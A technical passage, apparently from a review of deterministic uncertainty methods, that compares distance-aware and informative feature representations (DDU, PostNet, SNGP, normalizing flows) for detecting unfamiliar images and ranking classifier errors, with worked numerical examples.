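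The density term does not prevent the network from shrinking distances in some directions. A map that stretches one direction by a factor of 1000 and shrinks another by the same factor leaves volume unchanged, so the logarithm of its determinant is 0. If the data vary little in the first direction and a lot in the second, such a map may be optimal, since it makes the features look like a standard Gaussian.

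For deployment, Nalisnick and colleagues propose rejecting an input when its density is below the lowest training density minus some slack, and predicting equal probabilities for all classes on rejected inputs. This is an all-or-nothing version of the minimax prediction behind SNGP. Because the threshold depends on the least typical training image, one odd photograph can make the rule too permissive, as the marble countertop did for the domain filter. Even a well-chosen threshold fails if unfamiliar images have high density.

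Another option is to replace the weighted sum with a model of each class, such as a Gaussian mixture in feature space with one component per class. The mixture is trained to give each image high likelihood under its own class. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) reports that this approach classifies very poorly, even on mildly challenging tasks. The reason is again the imbalance between thousands of nats for the image and a few for its class.

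Ardizzone and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, addressed this with the information bottleneck. The original loss makes no sense for an invertible network, since $I(x;z)$ is infinite. Adding a small amount of noise to the input makes it finite, and density models for images already add such noise because pixel values are discrete. The resulting loss has the form

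$$L = L_X + \beta L_Y.$$

$L_X$ makes the features follow the Gaussian mixture, and $L_Y$ makes the mixture components correspond to the classes. A larger $\beta$ improves the classifier but worsens the density model.

Despite its name, this loss can only change how the network arranges information, not how much it keeps. Since $f$ is invertible, $f(x+\epsilon)$ always carries exactly as much information about $x$ as the noisy input $x+\epsilon$ does. Ardizzone and colleagues report high-quality uncertainty estimates and OOD detection, with almost the same accuracy as standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

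Invertible networks are computationally demanding because every layer must have as many dimensions as the input. For CIFAR-10, the network must keep all 3072 dimensions through to the final layer and model their joint density. Postels and colleagues list difficult training and strong architectural constraints among the approach's drawbacks.

The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ apart. A coupling layer with $s=-10$ and $t=1$ maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto one only 0.000045 wide, which contains about 380 representable numbers, so the inverse can recover $b$ only to about one part in 380. With $s=-17$, the whole interval rounds to exactly 1. Every $b$ in that interval then has the same computed output, which is feature collapse, even though the layer is mathematically invertible.

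Smaller errors can accumulate over many layers. *Invert to Learn to Invert* (2019) found that common invertible layers became unstable in very deep networks, and introduced one that allowed stable training with 400 layers. It is easy to check a trained network by running an image forwards and backwards through it and comparing the result with the original. But passing this check on familiar images doesn't guarantee an accurate inverse on unfamiliar ones, where $s$ can take values that never occurred in training.

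## Reading uncertainty from the density of features

Generative methods fit a density $q$ to the training features, whether distance-aware or informative, and use $-\log q(z)$ as the uncertainty score for a feature vector $z$. Adding training examples near $z$ raises the density there and lowers the score, which is how epistemic uncertainty should behave.

Density accounts for how the features of a class spread, which plain distance to the class centre ignores. Suppose the features of a class have mean $(0,0)$ and standard deviations of 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally far from the mean, but $(0,1)$ is ten standard deviations away and $(1,0)$ is only one. Under a Gaussian, the log density at $(0,1)$ is 49.5 nats lower than at $(1,0)$.

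### DDU: a Gaussian for each class

Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU to find out whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP are necessary once the features are well regularized. It keeps the ordinary softmax layer and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, using the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. Pass the training set through the network once more. For each class $c$, compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of the features, and the class's share $\pi_c$ of the training images.
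3. For a new input with features $z$, compute the density $q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$. If it is below a threshold chosen from the training data, treat the input as unfamiliar and disregard the softmax output.
4. If the density is high, use the softmax entropy to judge whether the input is clear or ambiguous.

DDU also makes two small changes to the network. Where a standard residual network halves the resolution, its shortcut connection reads only one pixel in each $2\times2$ block, whereas DDU averages all four. DDU then replaces ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

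An older method based on Mahalanobis distance uses one covariance matrix for all classes. Mukhoti and colleagues report that using a separate matrix for each class detects unfamiliar inputs better. Suppose the example above had a second class of equal size, with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The shared variance in the second direction would be about 0.5, so $(0,1)$ would appear to be only 1.4 standard deviations from the first class's mean instead of ten.

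Separate matrices need more data, however. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, whose features vary around their mean in at most 499 directions. A Wide ResNet has 640 features, so the covariance matrix is singular and the Gaussian has no density. A common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal, but that constant then determines how strongly the remaining 141 or more directions affect the score.

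The mixture could also predict the class through Bayes' rule, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues keep both because the best density model is generally not the best classifier. For example, suppose two equally common classes have features centred at 0 and 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and 4% of labels are swapped. The mislabelled points pull the fitted means to 0.4 and 9.6 and raise the standard deviations to 2.2. At $z=0$, the mixture gives the first class a probability of 0.9999, but the correct value is 0.96, which a softmax layer trained on the same features can learn.

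MIR and DCU use the same kind of mixture, but according to Postels and colleagues, MIR uses the marginal density $q(z)$, while DCU uses only the component of the predicted class. They say DDU also uses the predicted class, but Mukhoti and colleagues define DDU's score with the marginal density.

The marginal density and the predicted-class density usually rank inputs almost identically. When one component dominates and the classes are equally common, the log densities differ by a constant, $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats for ten classes. They can differ greatly when the softmax layer predicts one class but the features lie among those of another. The marginal density is then high and the predicted-class density is low, so only the predicted-class density reveals the disagreement.

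### Clear, ambiguous and unfamiliar digits

To test whether DDU separates the two kinds of uncertainty, Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and decodes them back into images, to blend the codes of two handwritten digits into one ambiguous image. An ensemble of classifiers then gave each blend several plausible labels, and disagreement among the classifiers helped the researchers remove images that resembled no digit. Half of the 120,000 training images are blends and half are ordinary digits.

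As in the experiment described at the start, softmax entropy separated clear from ambiguous digits but gave arbitrary values for pictures of clothing. The feature density of a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization separated clothing from digits without overlap but did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones, so the two scores complement each other.

The feature densities of clothing and digits overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two networks without residual connections or spectral normalization. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this overlap to feature collapse. The comparison is only weak evidence for their view, because these networks also differ from a ResNet-18 in several other ways.

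They also trained the ResNet-18 on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. The density of test images rose with the size of the training set while the softmax entropy stayed about the same, as one would expect if density reflects epistemic uncertainty and entropy reflects aleatoric uncertainty. But 1% of the data is only about 120 images per class, and a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the covariance matrices must have been singular or nearly so. The plotted log densities, some as low as about $-10^{14}$, also suggest this. Part of the rise in density may therefore reflect better-estimated covariance matrices and not lower epistemic uncertainty.

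Active learning is a more practical test. A network trains on a few labelled images, then retrains repeatedly as labels are added for the images it is most uncertain about. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 ordinary digits and added five at a time. Selecting images with DDU took 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 245 for softmax entropy. Selecting them by disagreement among an ensemble of three networks took 155, but required three times as much training.

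The difference was larger when the pool contained 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got much above 50%. Softmax entropy kept selecting ambiguous digits, from which the network learned little. SNGP and DUQ also did much worse than DDU. This pool is extreme, but a score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty will waste labels in any pool where ambiguous examples are common.

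### PostNet: density as a number of observations

DDU fits its density after training. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, instead trained the density model together with the classifier. Their method, PostNet, maps an input to a short feature vector $z$ and uses a separate normalizing flow for each class to compute the density $p(z\mid c)$. It then multiplies that density by the number $N_c$ of training examples in the class and adds 1:

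$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\,p(z\mid c).$$

The product is a pseudo-count, which stands for the number of examples of class $c$ that the model has observed at $z$. The values $\alpha_c$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean, $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$ with $\alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$, is the prediction. A large $\alpha_0$ concentrates the distribution around that mean and so indicates low epistemic uncertainty. With three classes, the calculation might look like this:

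| Input | Pseudo-counts | $\alpha_0$ | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50, 1, 0 | 54 | 0.944, 0.037, 0.019 |
| Ambiguous | 50, 50, 0 | 103 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.010 |
| Unfamiliar | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

For the unfamiliar input, the prediction is uniform, like the best worst-case prediction in the argument for SNGP.

PostNet does not need examples of unfamiliar inputs to learn to be uncertain, unlike earlier methods with Dirichlet outputs. A density must integrate to 1, so the pseudo-counts of a class integrate to $N_c$ over the feature space. If they are high near the training features, they must therefore be low elsewhere. Charpentier and colleagues describe this as a limited certainty budget.

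The budget limits total certainty over features, but not over inputs. With the collapsed feature $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, infinitely many inputs share the same pseudo-counts, so PostNet's total certainty over all inputs has no bound. Charpentier and colleagues criticize earlier Dirichlet methods for the same problem.

The pseudo-counts also depend on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature in a six-dimensional space divides all densities by $2^6=64$, so a count of 50 becomes about 0.8, although the features carry the same information. PostNet applies batch normalization to the features, which largely fixes their scale. Charpentier and colleagues added this step to make training more stable, because it helps keep the features where the flows' density is not close to zero.

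### PostNet's entropy term

PostNet minimizes the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, minus $\lambda$ times that distribution's entropy, with $\lambda=10^{-5}$. Charpentier and colleagues derive the entropy term from a Bayesian loss and say that it favours smooth distributions.

Postels and colleagues interpret the term as a remedy for feature collapse, though they acknowledge that Charpentier and colleagues do not explicitly mention that problem. The Dirichlet entropy is greatest when every $\alpha_c$ is 1, which means zero density at the training features. In their reading, the term therefore spreads the features out and raises feature entropy. For a deterministic network, they equate this with maximizing the mutual information between input and features, so they classify PostNet as an informative method.

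This equation holds for discrete features, but entropy behaves differently for continuous ones. Doubling a continuous feature raises its entropy by $\log 2$ without adding information. Even at a fixed scale, a network could raise the entropy of the feature $x_1$ by spacing its values more evenly while still ignoring $x_2$. The flows can also lower the density at the training features by moving probability elsewhere, without changing the features.

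A rough calculation shows how much spreading the term requires. For an example with a large parameter $\alpha$ for its own class and negligible pseudo-counts for the other $K-1$, the loss is approximately

$$(K-1)\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\lambda\log\alpha\right)$$

plus a constant. The first part comes from the cross-entropy and falls as the density rises, so it rewards packing the features of a class together. The second part opposes this. The sum is smallest at $\alpha=1/\lambda$, or 100,000. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so reaching that count takes a density of 20. In six dimensions, features spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.61 have that density.

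The term can therefore keep a class from shrinking to a point, but it does not determine what information the remaining spread carries. Charpentier and colleagues also found PostNet fairly insensitive to $\lambda$. The term may plausibly preserve information, but these arguments and results do not establish that it does.

PostNet's small feature space also limits how much information it can keep. Charpentier and colleagues chose a small space because densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions and because they wanted features relevant to the classification task. But such features may omit signs that an input is unfamiliar. Postels and colleagues needed ten dimensions or fewer for stable training, and their PostNet reached only 52.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 61.0% for a softmax network. In the *probly* benchmark, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, PostNet was among the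 worst methods at detecting images that differed greatly from the training set.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Keeping all the information would avoid feature collapse, but a density model can fail even when it is given the whole image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of SVHN house numbers in bits per dimension. This is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean more likely images. Glow assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, which averaged 2.389, than to CIFAR-10 test images, which averaged 3.464.

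Over 3072 pixel values, the difference amounts to about 3,300 bits in favour of images from a dataset the model was not trained on. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd images did not cause the difference. Glow trained on FashionMNIST likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958 for clothing. Two other types of generative model behaved in the same way. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood, so a detector can look reliable in one direction and fail in the other.

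The flow's log-likelihood has two terms, a feature density and a volume term. The feature density was slightly lower for house numbers, as one would want, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. The volume term can't be the only cause of the higher likelihood, though, because house numbers still had the higher likelihood when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow whose volume term was the same for every image.

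They explain the result for these constant-volume flows in terms of the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model's log density. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3072 dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but its samples almost never land near the mean because their average squared distance from it is 3072. Under this Gaussian, a second dataset with the same mean and half the variance in each dimension has an average log density 768 nats higher than the Gaussian's own samples. A dataset with less variation can therefore score higher than the training data, even when the model matches the training distribution exactly.

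The same can happen in feature space. With 640 dimensions, training features have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 640 from their class mean. An unfamiliar image whose features matched that mean would have a log density about 320 nats higher than the average for training images.

Postels and colleagues expect densities fitted to strongly regularized informative features to have the same problem as densities fitted to images, because the two tasks become more similar as the features describe the image more completely. This may be why the density score for first-layer ResNet features failed on house numbers.

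### Density depends on the coordinates

The volume term also shows why preserving all information cannot guarantee a good density score. Solving the change-of-variables formula for the density of the features $z=f(x)$ gives

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det J(x)\right|},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$. The features carry exactly the same information as the input, but their density also depends on how much $f$ stretches or shrinks volume at $x$.

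Suppose that $x$ is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian. Its density is 0.4 at $x=0$ and 0.0000015 at $x=5$, so a density score easily flags $x=5$ as unfamiliar. Now let the feature $f(x)$ be the fraction of the distribution that lies below $x$. This map is invertible, and its slope at each point equals the density there. The density of the feature is the density of $x$ divided by this slope, which is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so $x=0$ and $x=5$ get the same score. If the slope were even smaller around $x=5$, the unfamiliar value would have the higher density.

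A linear map changes all log densities by the same constant, so it leaves their ranking intact. Deep networks can change the ranking because they stretch space by different amounts in different places. In Glow, for example, images of house numbers were slightly less likely than CIFAR-10 images when ranked by the density of the features, but much more likely when ranked by the density of the pixels. The map between pixels and features is invertible, so both rankings use the same information.

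Even the exact density changes with the coordinates, so the problem does not come from the density model. One alternative is to divide the density by that of a reference distribution. Both densities change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But choosing the reference distribution amounts to making an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

Distance awareness limits the effect. If a map between spaces of equal dimension $n$ has bi-Lipschitz constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, then $|\det J|$ lies between $c_1^n$ and $c_2^n$. The difference in log density between two inputs can therefore change by at most $n\log(c_2/c_1)$. For the constants 0.729 and 1.331 from the three-layer example, this bound is 1.2 nats in two dimensions and 385 nats in 640. When there are many features, the bound therefore allows large changes in how inputs rank by density, even if the distortion is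 small.

### Why density need not predict error

As in the toy problem with flipped labels, a density score can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still rank errors poorly. Suppose two classes are equally common and have densities $q_1$ and $q_2$ at the features of an input. If those densities are correct, the best classifier errs there with probability

$$\frac{\min(q_1,q_2)}{q_1+q_2}.$$

This depends only on the ratio of the two densities, whereas the density score depends on their sum. With $q_1=q_2=0.4$, the input is familiar but ambiguous, as with blended digits, and the classifier is wrong half the time. With $q_1=0.0004$ and $q_2=0.000001$, the density is about 2,000 times lower, but the classifier is wrong only about once in 400 cases. Such an input could be a photograph of a cat on an unusual background, which the classifier still recognizes.

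Postels and colleagues give a similar explanation for why feature densities rank errors poorly in their experiments. Features contain information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, and unusual values of that information still lower the density. Making features more informative can worsen this problem, for instance by encoding the background in more detail. They also point out that a density fitted to one network's features ignores uncertainty about the network's weights, and suggest including it to improve the scores.

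Low density is still a reason for caution. The example assumes that both class densities are correct, but in sparse regions the model has little data to estimate them from, so its estimate of the error rate is unreliable. DDU therefore uses the softmax output only where the density is high. This gives a rule for handling each input, but it does not rank all predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Such a ranking would require weighing the ambiguity of familiar inputs against the unfamiliarity of others, and the density model provides no way to do this.

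## What each property guarantees and what it neglects

Distance awareness sets a minimum difference between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An informative representation may keep that difference but make it too small to show up in an uncertainty score.

### How the two properties are related

If a feature map $f$ satisfies the lower distance bound with $c_1>0$, different inputs have different features, so in principle the features determine the input exactly. The recovery is also stable, because an error of $\epsilon$ in the features causes an error of at most $\epsilon/c_1$ in the input. Distance-aware features are therefore also informative, as Postels and colleagues note.

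Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) object in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* that distance-aware features do not explicitly preserve information specific to each sample. This is wrong about the bi-Lipschitz condition, because a positive lower bound preserves every difference between inputs. The objection is stronger for actual networks, which rarely satisfy such a bound. It also applies to differences that are small in the chosen distance, because these can stay small in the features and be lost in noise.

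A one-to-one map need not be bi-Lipschitz, since it can distort distances without limit. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, proved that affine coupling layers have no bi-Lipschitz constants that hold for all inputs. These layers copy one half of the input, $a$, and multiply the other half, $b$, by a factor that depends on $a$. If a small change in $a$ raises the factor from 0.6 to 0.7, the output moves by 1 when $b=10$ and by 100 when $b=1000$. Keeping the factor between 0.5 and 1 prevents severe shrinking but still puts no upper bound on how much the layer can stretch distances. A layer that only adds a function of $a$ to $b$ does have global bounds if that function is Lipschitz.

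Behrmann and colleagues also ran unfamiliar images forwards and then backwards through a Glow network trained on CIFAR-10. The reconstruction contained infinite values for 37% of texture photographs, 39% of Tiny ImageNet images and every image of random noise. A Residual Flow, whose blocks have limited Lipschitz constants, never produced infinite values. But Glow reconstructed images of house numbers as accurately as CIFAR-10 images, so numerical failure cannot explain why it gives house numbers such high likelihoods.

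The training loss of a normalizing flow somewhat discourages it from shrinking distances. The loss includes a volume term, the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's singular values, so raising one singular value from 0.01 to 0.02 improves this term as much as raising another from 10 to 20. But the loss discourages shrinking only at the training data.

Features can be hard to use even when the network has a well-behaved inverse. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) trained invertible networks on the top halves of handwritten digits. The features held the same information whatever the weights, yet a linear classifier using them became more accurate during training. By training the same architecture against a classifier, they also found weights that made the features harder for a classifier to use than raw pixels. They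 compare such features to a PNG file, which contains the whole image in a form that a linear classifier can hardly use.

### A noisy linear example

A small calculation shows how the two properties affect detection. Let the input $x=(x_1,x_2)$ have independent standard normal coordinates, and let the features be

$$z = Sx + \text{noise},$$

where $S$ is diagonal with entries $s_1$ and $s_2$, its singular values, and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate. The features then carry

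$$I(x;z)=\tfrac12\log(1+s_1^2)+\tfrac12\log(1+s_2^2)$$

nats about the input. With singular values $(10,\,0.1)$, that is 2.31 nats, nearly all of them about $x_1$. The map stretches differences in $x_1$ tenfold and shrinks those in $x_2$ to a tenth. With $(1,1)$, the features carry only 0.69 nats, but $S$ preserves every distance.

A detector fits a Gaussian to the training features and flags the 5% of familiar inputs with the lowest density. Unfamiliar inputs follow the training distribution except for a shift of 5 in one coordinate.

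| Singular values | Information | Detected after a shift in $x_1$ | Detected after a shift in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.1 | 2.31 nats | 99.6% | 7% |
| 1, 1 | 0.69 nats | 90% | 90% |

The more informative features are better at detecting a shift in $x_1$ but almost useless for detecting a shift in $x_2$. A shift in $x_2$ moves the feature by 0.5, half its standard deviation, and the detection rate of 7% is barely above the false alarm rate.

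The Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely noisy features determine the input, makes the imbalance explicit. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) derives how this matrix changes under a reversible map $u=Z(x)$ with Jacobian $J$:

$$F(x)=J^\top F(u)\,J.$$

Describing the input by $u=Sx$ instead of $x$ leaves the mutual information unchanged but changes the matrix $F$, and with it the local measure of distance. Since $F(u)$ is the identity, $F(x)=S^\top S$. For singular values of 10 and 0.1, the diagonal entries of $F(x)$ are 100 and 0.01, so the features locate $x_1$ to within about 0.1 but $x_2$ only to within about 10.

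Without the noise in this example, the fitted Gaussian would undo the rescaling and detect both shifts equally well. A deterministic network adds no such noise, but rounding, variation in irrelevant details and errors in the fitted density similarly limit how well a score can detect shifts.

The example also shows that a representation can have both properties. Singular values of $(10,10)$ preserve all distances up to a common factor and give 4.62 nats, twice as much as $(10,\,0.1)$ gives.

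Zhang and colleagues overlook this role of scale when they argue that small Lipschitz constants increase feature collapse. They cite a theorem that, for Gaussian inputs, the values of a function with one output and Lipschitz constant $\tau$ concentrate more tightly around their mean as $\tau$ shrinks. But the values of $0.001x$ concentrate tightly while keeping all relative distances, and multiplying them by 1000 recovers $x$. Concentration is harmful only if the noise, or the length scale of the score, stays fixed as the features shrink.

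### The choice of distance

The bi-Lipschitz condition protects differences in proportion to the chosen input distance, which in several recent methods is Euclidean, as Nemani and colleagues note.

This distance can be larger for a change that barely affects an image's content than for one that alters an important detail. Adding 0.1 to each of the 3072 numbers in a $32\times32$ colour image brightens it slightly and moves it a distance of $0.1\sqrt{3072}=5.54$. Changing every number in a $5\times5$ patch by 0.5 moves the image only $0.5\sqrt{75}=4.33$, although the patch might contain the one detail that makes the image unfamiliar.

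A tight constraint forces distances in feature space to follow this ranking. The brightened image moves by at least $5.54\,c_1$ in feature space and the patched one by at most $4.33\,c_2$. The patch can move the features farther than the brightening only if the distortion $c_2/c_1$ exceeds 1.28, and ten times as far only if the distortion is at least 12.8. A looser constraint allows the network to learn a different ranking, which may be better or worse.

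Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads to a semantically meaningful distance rather than plain pixel distance. They reasoned that the upper bound keeps the network from overreacting to meaningless pixel changes, and the lower bound keeps it from ignoring meaningful ones. But neither bound distinguishes the two kinds of change, so the upper bound also limits the response to a small meaningful change, and the lower bound also forces a response to a large meaningless one. The argument works if the input distance is already meaningful, which their definition of distance awareness assumes by requiring a "suitable metric". However, the bounds from spectral normalization apply to Euclidean distances between the input arrays.

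Liu and colleagues add that networks can nearly preserve distances even when they greatly reduce the dimension. This can be true for a finite set of points or for natural images, but Smith and colleagues proved that it cannot be true for the whole input space.

Another option is to measure distance along the data manifold, the curved surface in input space near which natural inputs lie. For example, the two ends of a semicircle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the curve. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) defines representation collapse as the loss of these manifold distances. Manifold distance may match differences in meaning better than straight-line distance does, but it is defined only between points on the manifold, and an unfamiliar input may lie off it.

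### Matching the score to the features

With SNGP's kernel, $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$, a Gaussian process treats two inputs as related if their features lie within a distance of about 1.

The earlier linear map with singular values $(10,\,0.1)$, now without noise, stretches differences in $x_1$ by a factor of 10 and shrinks differences in $x_2$ by the same factor. An input that differs from a training example by 5 in $x_2$ has a feature only 0.5 away, which gives a kernel value of 0.88. An input that differs by 0.5 in $x_1$ has a feature 5 away, which gives a kernel value of 0.000004. The Gaussian process would therefore assign fairly low uncertainty to the very unusual input and nearly maximal uncertainty to the ordinary one. With a map that preserves distances, the two kernel values would be swapped.

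This example supports the rule by Postels and colleagues against using RBF kernels with features that are only informative, but the rule is too strong. An RBF kernel can still be computed on such features, and one with a separate length scale for each direction could completely correct the linear example. Those length scales are hard to learn, however, because the training data contain little information about directions in which they hardly vary. Informative features may also happen to have useful distances, but informativeness gives no reason to expect this, so these methods usually rely on a density model that adapts to the spread of the features. Such a model can correct a linear distortion but generally not an uneven one, because the density of a feature depends on the coordinates.

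Some methods require distances to be meaningful only between features. *Density-Softmax* (2023) guarantees that uncertainty reflects distance in feature space but, as the paper acknowledges, not in input space. It discourages the network from stretching distances, and its calibration error was significantly higher without this constraint. Because the constraint only limits stretching, it cannot by itself prevent feature collapse, in which the network maps different inputs to nearly the same features.

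The harm from collapse also depends on the output layer. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* argues that collapse is especially dangerous when a network predicts a mean and a variance separately. In binary classification, a single probability $p$ determines both the prediction and its variance, $p(1-p)$. A network whose output moves smoothly from 0.02 to 0.98 must pass through 0.5, where it is uncertain. In regression, the predicted mean can move from 0 to 10 while the predicted variance stays small, so a smooth network can collapse without any rise in its predicted uncertainty.

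### The cost of keeping everything

Features that retain everything about an input also retain details irrelevant to whether it is unfamiliar. Suppose a network has $n$ independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones only by a shift of 5 in one feature. That feature alone separates the groups with an AUROC above 0.999. A Gaussian density score adds up the squares of all $n$ features, so the ordinary variation of the others obscures the shift. Adding features removes no information, but this score's AUROC falls from about 0.99 with 10 features to 0.69 with 640 and 0.59 with 3072.

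The same calculation applies to features that preserve all distances. The lower bound makes the feature map one-to-one, so it cannot be completely invariant to any change in the input, including changes in nuisance detail.

This matters when a nuisance such as lighting changes after deployment. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) argues that features for detecting anomalies should be both informative and invariant. Taken literally, these aims conflict, because features that contain no information about lighting cannot retain everything about a photograph. Neither maximum information nor a fixed distance determines which differences the detector should ignore.

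Retaining detail might also leave less capacity for classification. The limit is more likely to be the weights and computation needed to arrange so much information in a form the classifier can use than the number of bits the features can hold. The label needs very few bits. DUE's 640 features, stored as 32-bit numbers, hold at most 20,480 bits. Glow's average likelihood for CIFAR-10 images corresponds to about 10,600 bits each, which would fit, although an arbitrary image of that size can need 24,576 bits, so the features cannot distinguish all possible images.

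The accuracies that Postels and colleagues measured with a ResNet-50 on uncorrupted test images give a partial test of this cost.

| Method | Property encouraged | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | none | 88.2% | 61.0% |
| DDU | distance awareness | 88.4% | 60.9% |
| SNGP | distance awareness | 90.3% | 61.1% |
| DUQ | distance awareness | 86.0% | did not converge |
| MIR | information | 88.9% | 61.7% |
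| DCU | information | 94.5% | 64.2% |
| PostNet | information | 88.2% | 52.0% |

MIR's reconstruction task did not reduce accuracy. DCU was the most accurate method, but it was trained for longer and with extensive data augmentation, so its accuracy may not be due to the information it retains. PostNet's low accuracy on CIFAR-100 may come from its small feature space, which restricts information. The results therefore suggest that a network can retain some additional information without losing accuracy. They do not test full retention, because Postels and colleagues chose each method's regularization strength to minimize the loss on validation data, which tends to avoid settings where the extra task seriously harms the classifier.

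### The trade-off under limited capacity

There is no logical incompatibility between the properties, but a limit on capacity can force a choice. Return to the noisy linear example, and suppose that a penalty on large weights keeps $s_1^2+s_2^2$ at or below 2. Let $x_1$ still have a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, but let $x_2$ have one of only 0.1. The information is now

$$\tfrac12\log(1+s_1^2)+\tfrac12\log(1+0.01\,s_2^2).$$

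This is largest, at 0.55 nats, when $s_1=\sqrt2$ and $s_2=0$, so the most informative map discards $x_2$. Preserving distances with $s_1=s_2=1$ gives only 0.35 nats.

Suppose an unfamiliar group has $x_2$ shifted by 5, or 50 training standard deviations. With the same 5% false alarm rate as before, the most informative features flag 5% of the group, which is chance level, and the distance-preserving features flag 99.6%. If $x_1$ is shifted by 5 instead, the most informative features do slightly better, flagging 96% of the group compared with 90%.

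Mutual information is an average over the training distribution, so a direction in which the training data barely vary contributes almost nothing to it. Yet an unusual value in that direction can be the clearest sign that an input is unfamiliar. Distance awareness preserves variation in all directions equally, including directions that are irrelevant or whose importance the chosen distance overstates. A representation with limited capacity has to trade precision about familiar variation against sensitivity to variation that the training data lack.

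A score can also detect such variation directly. Gillis and Trappenberg describe orthonormal certificates, a set of diverse functions trained to output zero on the training data, so that a non-zero output indicates an unfamiliar input. In the example, $x_2$ itself is nearly such a function. But certificates computed from a network's features can respond to $x_2$ only if the features retain it.

### Where the two approaches overlap

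Invertible residual networks are both distance-aware and informative, because the bound that makes each block invertible also preserves distances. Postels and colleagues still call the two approaches fundamentally different, because only one requires a distance.

The division looks even weaker in contrastive learning. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that, under certain assumptions, contrastive learning preserves distances between the hidden factors that produced the images, such as an object's position or the lighting.

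They assume that a one-to-one process $g$ turns each vector of hidden factors $v$, a point on a unit sphere, into an image. The vectors cover the sphere evenly, and the two views of a training pair come from nearby vectors, with a probability that falls in a particular way as the angle between them grows. The proof has three steps:

1. With unlimited comparison images, the contrastive loss becomes, up to constants, a cross-entropy between the true distribution of matching views and the one that the features imply.
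2. A sufficiently flexible network minimizes this cross-entropy by making the two distributions equal, which requires $f(g(v))\cdot f(g(v'))$ to be proportional to $v\cdot v'$ for all pairs.
3. A map between spheres that preserves these products can only rotate or reflect the sphere and change its radius.

Two images whose hidden factors are 60 degrees apart therefore get features 60 degrees apart. Zimmermann and colleagues obtained a similar result for factors that fill a box or another convex region, using a loss that contains a distance, which must match the distance that determines which views form a pair. So contrastive learning also depends on a choice of distance, which designers make indirectly when they choose the augmentations.

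Experiments by Tschannen and colleagues support this reading. They compared several critics, the functions that score whether two views match. A simple bilinear critic gave better features than a more flexible one, even though its bound on mutual information was looser. The flexible critic's features barely improved on raw pixels. The researchers suggest the method works because it brings matching views together and moves others apart, as in metric learning, where a network learns a useful distance from examples.

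The distances it learns need not resemble pixel distances. In another experiment, Tschannen and colleagues started with a network that left its input almost unchanged. They added the same random noise to both views. During contrastive training, the network suppressed much of the noise, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of its Jacobian rose steadily. Training thus distorted pixel distances more, even as it made the features more useful for classification.

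The theorem covers only images that $g$ can produce from the training range of hidden factors, which is an important limitation for detecting unfamiliar inputs. An image from outside that range may have no corresponding point on the sphere, and the proof does not rule out its features coinciding with those of a familiar image. A bi-Lipschitz bound over the whole input space would rule this out, but it would measure the separation between images in pixel space.

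## Measured comparisons: detecting unfamiliar inputs and ranking errors

The most direct comparison of these methods on real images is a 2022 benchmark by Postels and colleagues. They focused on error ranking because earlier work on DUMs had mainly tested OOD detection. They trained each method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested it on test images altered by 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The results are averages over five training runs.

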